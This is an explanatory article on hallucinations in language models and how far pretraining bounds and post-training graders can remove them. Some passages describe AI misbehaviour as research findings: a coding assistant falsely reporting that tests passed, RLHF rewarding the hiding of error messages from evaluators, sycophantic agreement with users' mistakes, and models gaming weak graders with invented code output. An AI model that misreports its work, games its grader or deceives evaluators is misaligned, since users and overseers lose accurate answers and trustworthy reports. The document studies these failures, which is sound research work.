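# Which hallucinations can training remove from language models?

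## What is a hallucination, and at which stage of training does it arise?

A large language model is a program that generates text piece by piece, each time choosing a likely continuation of the text so far. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek run on these models. They answer most ordinary questions correctly, but they also produce falsehoods in the same fluent, confident tone. Researchers call these falsehoods hallucinations. The first stage of training, pretraining, gives a model its command of language and most of its knowledge. The later stages, together called post-training, turn the model into an assistant, and one of their aims is to make it state fewer falsehoods. How far post-training can succeed at this depends on the kind of falsehood and its source.

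Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. In November 2025, they asked three chatbots what the letters PGGB stand for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". None of them answered "Production Guild of Great Britain" or "I don't know", either of which would have been a good answer.

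A hallucination is a plausible but false or unsupported statement that a language model presents as fact. "Plausible" excludes gibberish and misspellings, and "presents as fact" excludes fiction that the user asked for. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) uses a narrower definition that counts only false statements. The benchmark paper *HalluLens* (2025) compares an answer with the model's own sources instead of with the world: an "extrinsic" hallucination is inconsistent with the training data, and an "intrinsic" one is inconsistent with the text in the prompt. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) reports the argument for this approach, which is that testing for hallucination requires only the evidence the model was supposed to use, while testing for factual truth requires an outside authority.

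If a model repeats a popular myth from its training text, the answer is consistent with the training data, so it should not count as a hallucination under the *HalluLens* definition. That definition is sensible for diagnosing how a model stores knowledge. It is less suited to studying post-training, because developers try to train out both myths and invented claims, and a user who believes either is equally wrong.

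### Six kinds of hallucination

The wider definition covers at least six kinds of statement, which overlap at the edges.

- A repeated misconception is a false belief common in the training text, such as the claim that people use only ten per cent of their brains. TruthfulQA, a widely used test, consists of questions that invite such answers.
- A guess at an arbitrary fact fills in a detail that follows from no pattern and that the model would have had to memorise. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, an earlier version of the 2026 paper, asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, with the instruction to answer only if it knew. Three attempts produced 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. His birthday is in the autumn.
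- An addition unsupported by a supplied text appears when, say, a model summarises a company's annual report and adds that the chief executive plans to retire. The addition may even be true. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), a survey, makes the point that such additions often contain accurate information from elsewhere; the fault is that the source does not contain it.
- An invented citation refers to a book, article or judgment that does not exist. Lawyers have submitted court cases of this sort to judges, an example that Miao and Kearns (2025) use in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*.
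- Acceptance of a false premise occurs when a user asks in which year Einstein won his second Nobel Prize and the model supplies a year. He won one. *HalluLens* has a related task, NonExistentRefusal, with questions about things that do not exist.
- A false report of the model's own work concerns what the model did, as when a coding assistant writes that it ran the tests and they all passed, though it ran none.

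Someone with an encyclopaedia can catch the ten-per-cent myth in a minute. They would have to read the annual report carefully to catch the invented retirement, and check the log of what the assistant did to catch the false claim about the tests.

### The stages of training

Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most text. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words; one system cuts "DEEPSEEK" into D, EEP, SEE and K. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts its internal numbers so that the token that does come next gets a higher probability. Multiplying the probabilities of a document's successive tokens gives the probability of the whole document. If p is the distribution of the training text and p̂ is the model's approximation of it, pretraining minimises the cross-entropy, which is the average of −log p̂(x) over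 documents x from p. The documents are not labelled "true" or "false". Pretraining produces the base model, which continues text well but is a poor assistant, since a likely continuation of a question on the web may be another question.

Supervised fine-tuning keeps the same objective but trains on different text. People, or sometimes a stronger model, write example prompts with good answers, and the model learns to predict the tokens of those answers. By imitating these answers, it learns to reply to the question, keep a certain tone and, where the examples include refusals, refuse.

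Preference-based training replaces imitation with judgement. The developer takes a prompt, lets the model generate two or more answers, and has a judge pick the better one. Judges compare answers because people find it easier to agree on which of two is better than on a mark out of ten. A collection of such pairs can then train a reward model, usually a language model altered so that it outputs one number r(x, y) for an answer y to a prompt x. Training fits these numbers to the judges' choices through the formula

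P(judge prefers y₁ to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores correspond to an even chance, and a lead of 2 points to a chance of about 88%. The reward model can then score answers that no judge has seen. It does so on the strength of whatever features the judges' preferences had in common, and looks nothing up.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, uses the reward model as its grader. The model answers fresh prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. What it maximises, on average, is

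r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)],

where π is the model in training, π₀ is the model at the start of this stage and β sets the weight of the second term. That term is the KL penalty. It charges the model for moving away from its starting probabilities, and without it the model tends to drift towards odd text that happens to score well. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF, follows the same procedure, except that another language model, often working from written principles, makes some or all of the comparisons.

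Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, reaches a similar goal without a separate reward model. For any reward r, the model that maximises the RLHF objective has probabilities proportional to π₀(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β). Solving for the reward gives β log[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)] plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. The constant cancels in a comparison of two answers to the same prompt, so the developer can put this expression into the formula for the judge's choice and fit the language model directly to the pairs. Standard DPO therefore learns from a fixed set of pairs, whereas RLHF and RLAIF score answers that the model generates during training.

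Judges' own preferences also influence post-training. *A practical risk framework for large language model use in life science* warns that fine-tuning, typically through RLHF, also induces sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user and avoid contradiction. A sycophantic assistant seems likely to accept false premises, so post-training can add hallucinations as well as remove them.

In the last stage, reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards, a program replaces the judge. It sets the reward by comparing the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, or by running code against tests. These checks cost little to run, and an answer is unlikely to pass them just by sounding good. But they cover only what the program examines, so a correct final number earns full reward even if the sentences around it are false. Not all developers follow this order strictly, and some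 go back and forth between stages.

### Why error-free text still leaves errors

Some hallucinations repeat myths in the training text. *Hallucination to Truth* (2025), a review of fact-checking research, observes that models absorb inaccuracies and fiction and have no explicit mechanism for telling them from truth. But Kalai, Nachum, Santosh Vempala and Edwin Zhang, three of whom work or worked at OpenAI, prove that cleaner text would not eliminate hallucinations.

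Such a result is hard to prove because a model can trivially avoid errors. It can answer "I don't know" to everything, or recite its (error-free) training text word for word. But pretraining rewards approximating language, and both models are useless for that. A perfect copy of the true distribution would also make no errors, but learning it would require a prohibitive amount of text. The theorem therefore has to cover models that approximate language well but imperfectly.

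Kalai and colleagues do this by turning generation into a yes-or-no task. They take a finite set of plausible statements and divide it into valid ones, V, and errors, E. Then they imagine a test in which half the items are valid statements, drawn as in the training text, and half are errors picked at random. Any language model can sit this test: count a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. If err is the probability that the model generates an error, and err_iiv is the share of test items that it misclassifies ("iiv" for "is it valid"), then

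err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ.

The term |V|/|E| is tiny when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The term δ measures miscalibration as the difference between the share of the training text that consists of statements above the 1/|E| threshold and the share of the model's output that does.

The proof has two cases, one for each way a model can fail the test. If the model wrongly accepts a false statement, it generates that statement with probability above 1/|E|. The statement makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test, which is where the factor of 2 comes from. The model wrongly rejects a true statement when it gives that statement too little probability. If the model is calibrated, the total probability of statements below the threshold is about right, so the missing probability goes to other statements below the threshold, nearly all of which are false.

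The size of err_iiv depends on the subject. Spelling follows patterns, so a model trained on enough text can easily tell correct spellings from incorrect ones. Birthdays don't follow patterns, and OpenAI compares the problem to sorting photographs of pets by the pet's birthday, which no algorithm could do however many photographs it was trained on.

For arbitrary facts the paper replaces err_iiv with something one can count. Call a question a singleton if the training text answers it exactly once, and let the singleton rate sr be the number of singletons divided by N, the number of training examples. Then, with a probability of at least 99%,

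err ≥ sr − 2/|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where |E_c| is the number of wrong answers available for a question (the smallest such number, if questions differ). In words, the hallucination rate of a base model, here the share of its responses that are false, is at least roughly the fraction of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of birthday facts appear once in the training text, a base model should hallucinate on at least about 20% of birthday facts. "About" covers the correction terms. A birthday has 364 wrong dates, which takes off half a percentage point. With 100 million training examples the next term takes off another one and a half, so that a perfectly calibrated model would still be wrong at least 18% of the time. With only a million examples the same term would take off nearly 12 points, and the guarantee would be much weaker.

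Facts that appear only once in the training text matter because they indicate how many facts the text left out. The idea goes back to Alan Turing, and I. J. Good published it in 1953. If a birdwatcher logs 100 sightings, and 20 of them are of species that appear in the log only once, the chance that the next sighting is of a new species is about 20%. By the same logic, if many birthdays appear only once in a text, many more are missing from it. The model has no information about the missing birthdays, so a calibrated model, which gives dates about as often as its training text does, produces one of 365 dates at random.

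By contrast, practically all country capitals appear many times in the training text, so the singleton rate is zero and the bound sets no minimum error rate. Base models could still get capitals wrong, but they rarely do.

References to books and articles fit the pattern less well. Kalai and colleagues concede that authors, publishers and libraries mention a publication repeatedly, so its singleton rate should be low, yet invented references have been a notorious kind of hallucination. They suggest that the cause may be the model itself, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database. Letter counting is a clearer example of an error caused by a poor model. Kalai and colleagues report in the 2025 version that DeepSeek-V3, which receives tokens rather than letters, answered 2 or 3 in ten trials when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that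 first writes out its working, spelled the word letter by letter and found the single D. A better procedure removed this error because no fact was missing from the training text, but it would not help with a birthday that the text never recorded.

### How well the bound holds up

Miao and Kearns tested the relationship in models small enough to control completely. They trained simple word-pair models on 10,000 statements about films (actor, co-star, title, director, genre, year) and varied how often each statement recurred. As the share of facts seen once (the singleton rate) rose from 0 to 100%, the share of generated statements that were false rose from about 0 to about 50%, in a nearly straight line. The singleton rate alone would give twice that slope, but the result is consistent with the bound, which subtracts miscalibration, because miscalibration rose too. They then fine-tuned four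 Transformer models from the T5 and GPT-2 families on 10,000 made-up biographies, and again found fewer hallucinations when fewer facts appeared only once.

The second experiment, which bears more directly on post-training, deliberately miscalibrated a model by repeating 5% of the training examples ten times towards the end of fine-tuning. In the smallest T5 model, false statements fell by roughly 40%, while errors on prompted questions stayed near their earlier level. The repeated examples drew probability away from the uncertain tail of the distribution, where hallucinations come from. However, the altered model missed the slow gains in accuracy that the untouched model continued to make. The method is also fragile. In the GPT-2 models, late repetition increased hallucination, and only early repetition reduced it, by 8–10%. All these models are tiny by current standards and the facts are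 formulaic, so the experiment is good evidence for the mechanism but weak evidence for the size of the effect in a commercial assistant.

The original theorem, which Kalai and Vempala published in 2024 without prompts or abstentions, assumes that every statement absent from the training text is equally likely to be true. In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) object that this is wrong in science, where known results make some untested conjectures far more promising than others. Under the original assumption, a model could hardly ever discover anything. They add a "frontier" of conjectures, each with an intermediate chance of being true, and show that a model produces discoveries and hallucinations there in a fixed ratio. If each conjecture has an even chance of being true, a model can expect one discovery per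 hallucination. When they trained models to propose chemical formulas and DNA changes, including more facts that appeared only once in the training data led to more correct new proposals. *Innovation* (2026) reaches a related result in a different framework, where a model that puts any probability on statements outside its training text must hallucinate at a comparable rate, however large the text. Both papers suggest that training a model never to go beyond its evidence would also prevent it from making some true statements.

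### Why the bound does not condemn post-training

Everything above depends on δ being small. A model is calibrated if its confidence, stated or implied, matches how often it is right. For example, when a calibrated weather forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, it rains about 30% of the time. The theorem requires much less than this, because δ compares the two shares at a single threshold.

Pretraining tends to produce calibrated models. If too much or too little of a model's output lay above the threshold, multiplying the probabilities of all statements above it by some constant and rescaling would lower the cross-entropy. Training that minimises cross-entropy should make such a simple improvement on its own. Measurements of base models mostly support this. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) found that nearly all the base models it tested were well calibrated when they answered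 directly, even those with a billion parameters or fewer, but not when they reasoned step by step first.

Post-training has no such tendency toward calibration. The same paper compared three versions of Mistral-7B: the base model, one after supervised fine-tuning, and one after supervised fine-tuning and DPO. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated and the other two less so. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025), however, found that supervised fine-tuning made models visibly over-confident on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. These results need not conflict, because the first paper measures confidence in the meaning of a free answer and the second measures confidence in a multiple-choice option. Either way, the bound's assumption that the model is calibrated holds less well after pretraining.

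So the theorem does not show that later training must fail. Kalai and colleagues say this in the 2025 version, where they describe a system that looks up a fixed list of questions in a database, does arithmetic with a calculator and answers "I don't know" to everything else. This system never hallucinates, but it is badly calibrated in the theorem's sense because it abstains far more often than the training text does. In the earlier birthday example, a model that abstained on every person it had never read about would make no errors on that 20% of birthdays, and δ would grow by about 20 points, which lowers the theorem's minimum error rate to zero.

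A large δ doesn't guarantee honesty, though. A model that names one date for each unknown person with complete confidence is just as miscalibrated as the one that abstains, and it is wrong 364 times in 365. Post-training has to break calibration by making the model abstain instead of guess confidently, and whether it does so depends on what the grader rewards.

### How to count hallucinations

The reported size of a reduction in hallucinations depends on the metric. Accuracy is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly, so abstentions count as failures. The hallucination rate is the share of answers or claims that are false, and papers differ in the total they divide by.

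| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 50 | 40 |
| Wrong | 45 | 12 |
| Abstentions | 5 | 48 |
| Accuracy | 50% | 40% |
| Errors per question | 45% | 12% |
| Errors per attempted answer | 47% (45 of 95) | 23% (12 of 52) |
| Errors per question not answered correctly | 90% (45 of 50) | 20% (12 of 60) |

Model A has higher accuracy, and since most benchmarks report accuracy, they reward its guessing. Model B has a lower hallucination rate under every definition, but the margin varies. Its error rate is 73% lower per question, 51% lower per attempted answer and 78% lower per question not answered correctly. Users can estimate how often to expect a falsehood from the errors per question, and how far to trust a given answer from the errors per attempted answer. The third rate measures how often a model that lacks the right answer gives a wrong one instead of abstaining, which model A does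 nearly always, at 90%.

Real models can differ as sharply. Kalai and colleagues ran two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, and abstained on 2.6%. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and abstained on 63.2%. The newer model made 73% fewer errors across all questions, mostly because it abstained more often. Among attempted answers, the error rate fell from 79% to 57%, a reduction of little more than a quarter.

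The hallucination rate for long answers also depends on whether we count false claims or answers that contain them. If a model writes a biography with twenty claims and one is false, the rate is 5% per claim and 100% per answer. The theorem of Kalai and colleagues uses the stricter count, in which a single false claim makes the whole answer an error. Miao and Kearns tested both free writing and direct questions, and warn that a model may recall facts well when prompted but still invent them when it writes unprompted.

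Some benchmarks report calibration error alongside accuracy, but it cannot replace any of these rates. A model that answered every question wrongly, with 0% confidence in each answer, would have a calibration error of zero.

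## Why does training tend to remove the errors its grader can observe?

Post-training changes a model using the scores given by a grader, which may be a person, a reward model, another language model or a program. Training makes a false statement rarer if it lowers the score, but an error the grader fails to notice leaves the score unchanged, so training does not push the model to stop making it.

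### One round of training

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, set out the steps of group relative policy optimisation, a common algorithm for this kind of training:

1. The model samples several answers to the same prompt, for example eight.
2. The grader scores each answer.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's "advantage".
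4. The algorithm adjusts the model so that answers with a positive advantage become more likely and answers with a negative advantage become less likely.

Suppose six of eight answers to a history question are true and two are false, and the grader gives 1 to the true ones and 0 to the false ones. The average score is 0.75. Each true answer has an advantage of about +0.6 and each false one about −1.7, so training makes the false answers less likely. A grader who does not know the history might give all eight answers a 1, in which case every advantage is zero and the round changes nothing. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of grader errors, notes that groups with identical scores are common even when the grader is correct, since the model may get every answer right or every answer wrong.

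*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) proves a more general result for RLHF when evaluators see only part of what an assistant did and fill in the rest from their own beliefs. Even with unlimited comparisons, RLHF then favours the behaviour that looks best given those beliefs, which may not be the best behaviour. For example, if an assistant installing software can hide error messages, and evaluators take their absence as a good sign, training rewards hiding them. When evaluators see everything, their comparisons contain enough information to identify the best behaviour. The proof assumes that evaluators choose according to a standard formula for noisy but rational judgement. Lang and colleagues consider this assumption optimistic and cite experiments in which people with limited time rewarded deceptive answers.

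### Where training ends up

Repeating these rounds moves the model towards the optimum of the RLHF objective, the average reward minus the KL penalty of weight β. At that optimum, the model gives answer y to prompt x with probability

π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where π₀ is again the starting model and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a short proof. Solving the formula for r and substituting it into the objective gives

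β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*),

where KL is a measure of the distance between two distributions. The first term does not depend on the model in training. The distance is never negative and equals zero only when π = π*, so π* is the unique best choice.

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets the formula as an update of beliefs, in which the starting model is the prior and exp(r/β) is the strength of the evidence for each answer. This explains why answers that were likely before training keep some of their advantage. Without the penalty, the optimal model would put all its probability on the highest-scoring answer or answers.

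The smaller the weight β, the more strongly the model responds to a difference in reward. If one answer's reward is 0.1 higher than another's, its odds against the other are multiplied by 1.1 when β is 1, by 1.6 when β is 0.2, and by 148 when β is 0.02.

### What the grader's eyesight is worth

Now let the grader give 1 to any answer it accepts and 0 to any answer it recognises as false. It always accepts the true answer, and it catches a particular false answer with probability d. The false answer also earns a style bonus b, because it sounds confident or includes more detail. On average the true answer scores 1 and the false answer scores 1 − d + b. Z(x) cancels when we compare two answers to the same prompt, so training multiplies the odds of the false answer against the true one by

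exp((b − d)/β).

In this example, two errors each start with a probability of 50%. One is the myth that people use only 10% of their brains, which the grader catches 90% of the time. The other is the wrong university for a little-known chemist's doctorate, which the grader catches 5% of the time. The table gives the probability of each error after training.

| Error | Style bonus b | β = 1 | β = 0.2 | β = 0.02 |
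|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myth (d = 0.9) | 0 | 29% | 1% | almost 0% |
| Myth (d = 0.9) | 0.1 | 31% | 2% | almost 0% |
| Wrong university (d = 0.05) | 0 | 49% | 44% | 8% |
| Wrong university (d = 0.05) | 0.1 | 51% | 56% | 92% |

With β = 0.2 and no style bonus, the myth nearly disappears, but the rate of the wrong university falls only to 44%. Adding a bonus of 0.1 barely makes the myth more common. That bonus is twice the average penalty for the wrong university, however, so the wrong university's rate rises to 56%.

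The sign of b − d determines whether an error becomes more or less common, and β determines by how much. Stronger training will eventually remove an error if the grader catches it even slightly more often than style compensates for it, but will make the error nearly universal if style compensates slightly more often. So when the rate of an error has barely changed, a developer can't tell from this alone whether more training would help.

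If the grader also rejects true answers with probability m, the exponent becomes (b + m − d)/β, so these rejections do as much harm as a style bonus of the same size. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, Gupta and Joshi report that a language model used as a grader accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. A rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers but rejected 10.4% of correct ones, since it can treat "1/2" and "0.5" as different answers. These rates put d − m at about 0.5 for the language model and 0.9 for the rule-based checker.

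Rad and colleagues tested whether d − m sets the direction of learning. They trained a three-billion-parameter model to write Python programs, without a KL penalty. They scored the programs with unit tests and flipped some of the scores at random. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of the 594 test problems on its first attempt. With correct scores (d − m = 1), it solved 20.8% after two passes through the training problems. With uninformative scores (d − m = 0) it solved 13.4%, and with slightly misleading scores (d − m = −0.1) it solved 0.16%. This is good evidence for the sign rule, at least for random errors and one small model.

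### Does style really outweigh truth?

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) asserts that rewarding verbosity and confidence shifts models towards detailed fabrications, but it does not measure the effect. There is better evidence on rewards for agreeing with the user. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove that training towards the KL-penalised optimum makes a behaviour more common exactly when the behaviour is positively correlated with exp(r/β) among the starting model's answers. The odds formula above is the case with two answers.

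They then took factual questions from TruthfulQA, TriviaQA and similar tests and added a user's mistaken belief to each. For every question they generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the answers that endorsed the mistake scored higher on average, meaning that the bonus for agreeing with the user exceeded the penalty for falsehood.

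The scores also predicted behaviour. Shapira and colleagues let a model generate several answers and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more answers made agreement with the mistake more common on questions where agreement scored higher, and rarer on the others. The researchers had instructed the model to agree or to correct when they measured the scores, so the 30–40% figure may differ for answers that a model gives without such instructions. Still, the reward models often scored the error higher even though the questions had known answers.

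### What the calculation assumes

The percentages in the table are an illustration, and they depend on several assumptions:

- Training reaches the optimum. Real training usually stops earlier, and *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that an explicit KL penalty often changes little compared with stopping once the model has moved a set distance. It is safer to read β as the overall strength of training than as a setting that a developer could look up.
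- There are two possible answers with even starting odds. If the myth started at 90% instead of 50%, the same training would leave it at 9% instead of 1%.
- The grader never rejects the true answer, and the true answer earns no style bonus of its own. If both answers sound equally confident, b is zero.
- The model can adjust its answer to each question separately.
- The detection rate d and the bonus b stay the same throughout training.

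The last assumption is the least realistic, because some false answers are easier to catch than others. Training removes the easy ones first, so the grader catches a smaller share of what is left. Better models also make errors that are harder to spot. Gupta and Joshi describe a grader without reference answers that detected 68% of the wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a stronger one.

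In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, where a program can always compute the correct answer, and added faults to the grader. Moderate random errors only delayed learning. When the grader accepted any answer close to the correct one, the models learned to give close answers. By about step 50, the grader was accepting almost every wrong answer they gave, and learning stalled below the level models reached with a correct grader.

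In another version, the grader accepted any answer that contained a particular word. When the word was "Certainly", performance plateaued, because a model can open with it and still do the sum correctly. When the word was "python", performance collapsed as the model began to write imitation program code followed by an invented output. According to Gupta and Joshi, it ended with 0.6% of its answers correct, compared with 85.6% under a sound grader. The grader's rules had not changed, and it wrongly accepted few answers at the start of training. The average detection rate at the start can therefore be a poor guide to the result, which also depends on whether the model can learn to produce the errors that the grader misses.

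### When the grader compares two answers

Much post-training uses comparisons instead of scores. Suppose graders see the true answer and the false one side by side and prefer the true one in a share q of cases. The formula that fits reward models to such choices then implies that the true answer's reward is higher by log(q/(1 − q)). Putting this lead into the optimum multiplies the odds of the false answer by

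((1 − q)/q)^(1/β).

With β = 1 and even starting odds, the model ends up giving the false answer exactly as often as graders prefer it. A smaller β exaggerates the majority's view. At β = 0.2 the power is 5, so if 55% of graders prefer the truth, the false answer falls from 50% to 27%. If 45% do, it rises to 73%. (The rewards here are on a different scale from the scores of 0 and 1, so the same β has a different effect.)

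If q is exactly one half, training changes nothing. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) say that a model should know about a misconception that 50% of people believe, but should not assert it in half its answers. But if the graders come from the same population and each chooses the answer they believe, q is one half, and training on their comparisons cannot make the model assert the misconception less often. To do that, the developer needs graders who are better informed than average or who look things up.

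Training on comparisons can also turn graders' slight preference for a confident style into a large increase in errors. Suppose graders catch the false answer with probability d and then always choose the true one, but otherwise pick the false answer 60% of the time because it sounds more confident. For the wrong university, with d = 0.05, they choose the true answer in only 43% of comparisons, and training at β = 0.2 raises the error rate from 50% to 80%. Training on these graders' choices reduces an error only if they catch it more than one time in six.

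DPO reaches the same optimum, with the language model's own probabilities standing in for the reward. For a preferred answer w and a rejected answer l, it minimises

−log σ(β log[π(w|x)/π₀(w|x)] − β log[π(l|x)/π₀(l|x)]),

The expression inside the logistic function σ measures how far training has moved the model towards w and away from l. Each step raises the probability of w relative to l, and the step is larger when the model's implied reward is higher for l than for w. If many graders judge the same pair and 90% choose the true answer, the average loss is lowest when σ outputs 0.9. Solving for the model's probabilities gives the same factor, ((1 − q)/q)^(1/β).

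A dataset often contains only one judgement of each pair. As *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) explains, this looks like q = 1, and the DPO optimum then gives the rejected answer no probability whatever the value of β, even if the judge was wrong and that answer was true. Stopping early and learning from many similar pairs at once should weaken this effect, but neither corrects a mistake that most judges share.

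### Two further conditions

Training cannot remove every error, even with a perfect grader. It can remove an error only if the model sometimes produces a better answer and can distinguish the cases where its answer should change from those where it should not.

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen answers that the model samples. The formula multiplies an answer's starting probability by a factor, so a probability of zero stays zero. Rare answers are also hard to strengthen. If a model picks one of 365 dates at random for an unknown person's birthday, a group of eight samples will include the right date only about 2% of the time. In the other 98%, all eight answers score 0 and the model learns nothing. In Rad and colleagues' analysis, a model learns fastest on questions it gets right about half the time. With a perfect grader, it initially improves more than a hundred times more slowly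 on a question it gets wrong 99% of the time.

When a model doesn't know someone's birthday, the better answer is usually "I don't know". Reinforcement learning can teach this answer only if the model sometimes produces it and the grader scores it above a wrong date. A grader that gives 1 for the right date and 0 for everything else scores the two equally. Kalai and colleagues point out that this favors guessing, since a guess might earn the point. Supervised fine-tuning can teach an answer the model would never have sampled, because people write the examples.

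Fixed preference pairs have a related weakness, because each pair constrains only the odds between its two answers. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) proves for IPO, a close relative of DPO, that an answer missing from the pairs can end up with almost any probability. Training might therefore lower the probability of one invented university while raising that of another that no grader has seen. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) point out in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* that DPO's guarantees require data that cover every policy the model might adopt, whereas their ensemble method needs coverage of only one. Sampling fresh answers during training helps because a new error can reach the grader as soon as the model starts to make it.

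The other condition is that the model can distinguish recalling from guessing. Suppose it has learned where 40 out of 100 chemists took their doctorates and guesses for the other 60. If its internal processing differs between recalling and guessing, training can make it abstain on the 60 and still answer the 40. If the processing is the same, any change that suppresses the guesses also suppresses the correct answers. The formula leaves out this difficulty because it treats every question separately. A neural network uses the same parameters for all its answers, so what it learns on one question affects its answers to others. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that a real language model may be unable to represent the optimal distribution.

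### Can a weak grader teach a general habit of truthfulness?

The best objection to the argument so far also rests on that sharing of internal numbers. A grader might catch few errors about obscure chemists but many about brains, history and geography. If all these errors come from one tendency, such as asserting things without good grounds, then penalizing the errors the grader catches could weaken that tendency on every subject.

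The same arithmetic shows how large this effect could be. Suppose half the questions resemble the brain myth, with a detection rate d of 0.9, and half resemble the chemist's university, with d = 0.05. If the model cannot treat the two groups differently, it responds to the average detection rate, 0.475. With β = 0.2 and no style bonus, both kinds of error then fall from 50% to about 9%. If the model treated the groups separately, the error rates would be 44% for the chemist questions and 1% for the myths. But if the model can tell which subjects the grader checks well, it scores higher by being careful on those and careless on the rest. So the objection succeeds if the model can learn to recognize when it has no grounds for an answer more easily than it can learn to recognize when the answer won't be checked.

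Experiments with noisy graders offer some support. In the programming experiment, Rad and colleagues tried a grader that accepted every correct program and 70% of incorrect ones. Accuracy on new problems still rose by 1.8 points, compared with 8.0 under perfect grading. Gupta and Joshi report a mathematics experiment in which researchers reversed the scores on 40% of the training questions, so wrong answers to those questions earned the reward. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, close to the 75.9% it reached with clean scores. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% of the questions had reversed scores.

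But these faults were random. Nothing about a question revealed that its scores were reversed, so the model had no general rule for exploiting them. Human graders miss errors more predictably, especially on obscure subjects, in long answers and when they have no time to open the sources. A model can recognise an obscure subject, so it could learn to exploit the errors graders miss there. These experiments also measured only programming and mathematics, and a model can improve at both while still inventing biographical details as often as before.

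A direct test would divide factual questions into subjects the grader can check and subjects it cannot. One model would train on both, and a control model only on the unchecked subjects. Independent fact-checkers with better sources would then count each model's false claims on the unchecked subjects. If truthfulness is a general habit, the model trained on both should make fewer errors there than the control, without also giving fewer correct answers. Repeating the test with unchecked subjects that look less and less like the checked ones would be especially informative. If the benefit persisted even when the model could easily tell the two apart, the detection rate for each kind of error would matter much less than the formula implies.

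## How much does preference-based training reduce repeated misconceptions?

Popular myths should be among the easiest errors for preference-based training to remove, because a grader can usually recognise a myth or look it up. The early evidence comes from the test introduced in *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021). On this test, InstructGPT, an assistant OpenAI built from its base model GPT-3, gave true and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. Nearly all of that gain came from the preference stage. For a different error, inventing details absent from a supplied text, supervised fine-tuning produced the improvement and the preference stage partly reversed it.

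### How TruthfulQA works

The test has 817 short questions in 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracy theories. One is whether coughing can stop a heart attack, and another is what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot. GPT-3 answered that coughing can help and that people who crack their knuckles a lot may develop arthritis. Lin and colleagues call such answers imitative falsehoods, meaning false statements that are likely given the training text. A model that learns the text better should produce more of them.

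TruthfulQA contains two batches of questions. The first batch was made up of questions that some people would get wrong. Each was tried several times on the largest GPT-3 model (175 billion parameters), and those it consistently answered correctly were removed, which left 437. Another 380 were then written with the benefit of seeing what misled the model, but these were not tested on it.

An answer counts as truthful if it asserts nothing false, by a strict literal standard under which "Libras have friendly personalities" is false. It counts as informative if it reduces the uncertainty that the question raised. A model could score 100% for truth by always replying "No comment", which is truthful but uninformative, so the share of answers that are both truthful and informative is a more useful measure.

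A person with internet access and a suggested two minutes per question gave true answers 94% of the time, and answers that were both true and informative 87% of the time. GPT-3 did best with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, giving true answers 58% of the time and answers that were both true and informative 21% of the time.

People scored all these answers. Because this is slow, Lin and colleagues also trained a smaller GPT-3 model to predict whether people would judge an answer true, and a similar model to judge whether it was informative. The first model predicted the human judgments with 90–96% accuracy.

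### Why larger base models did worse

Larger models usually do better on language tests, but they did worse on TruthfulQA. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model answered that a mirror is a piece of glass that reflects light, while the largest answered that you would have seven years of bad luck. In GPT-Neo/J, a separate model family based on the GPT-3 design, the largest model was 17% less truthful than one a sixtieth of its size.

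Part of this trend has little to do with myths. The small model's remark about glass is true only because it doesn't answer the question, and larger models gave more informative answers. The researchers had also kept questions that the largest GPT-3 model got wrong, which put that model at a disadvantage. But they had not selected any questions against GPT-Neo/J, which showed the same trend.

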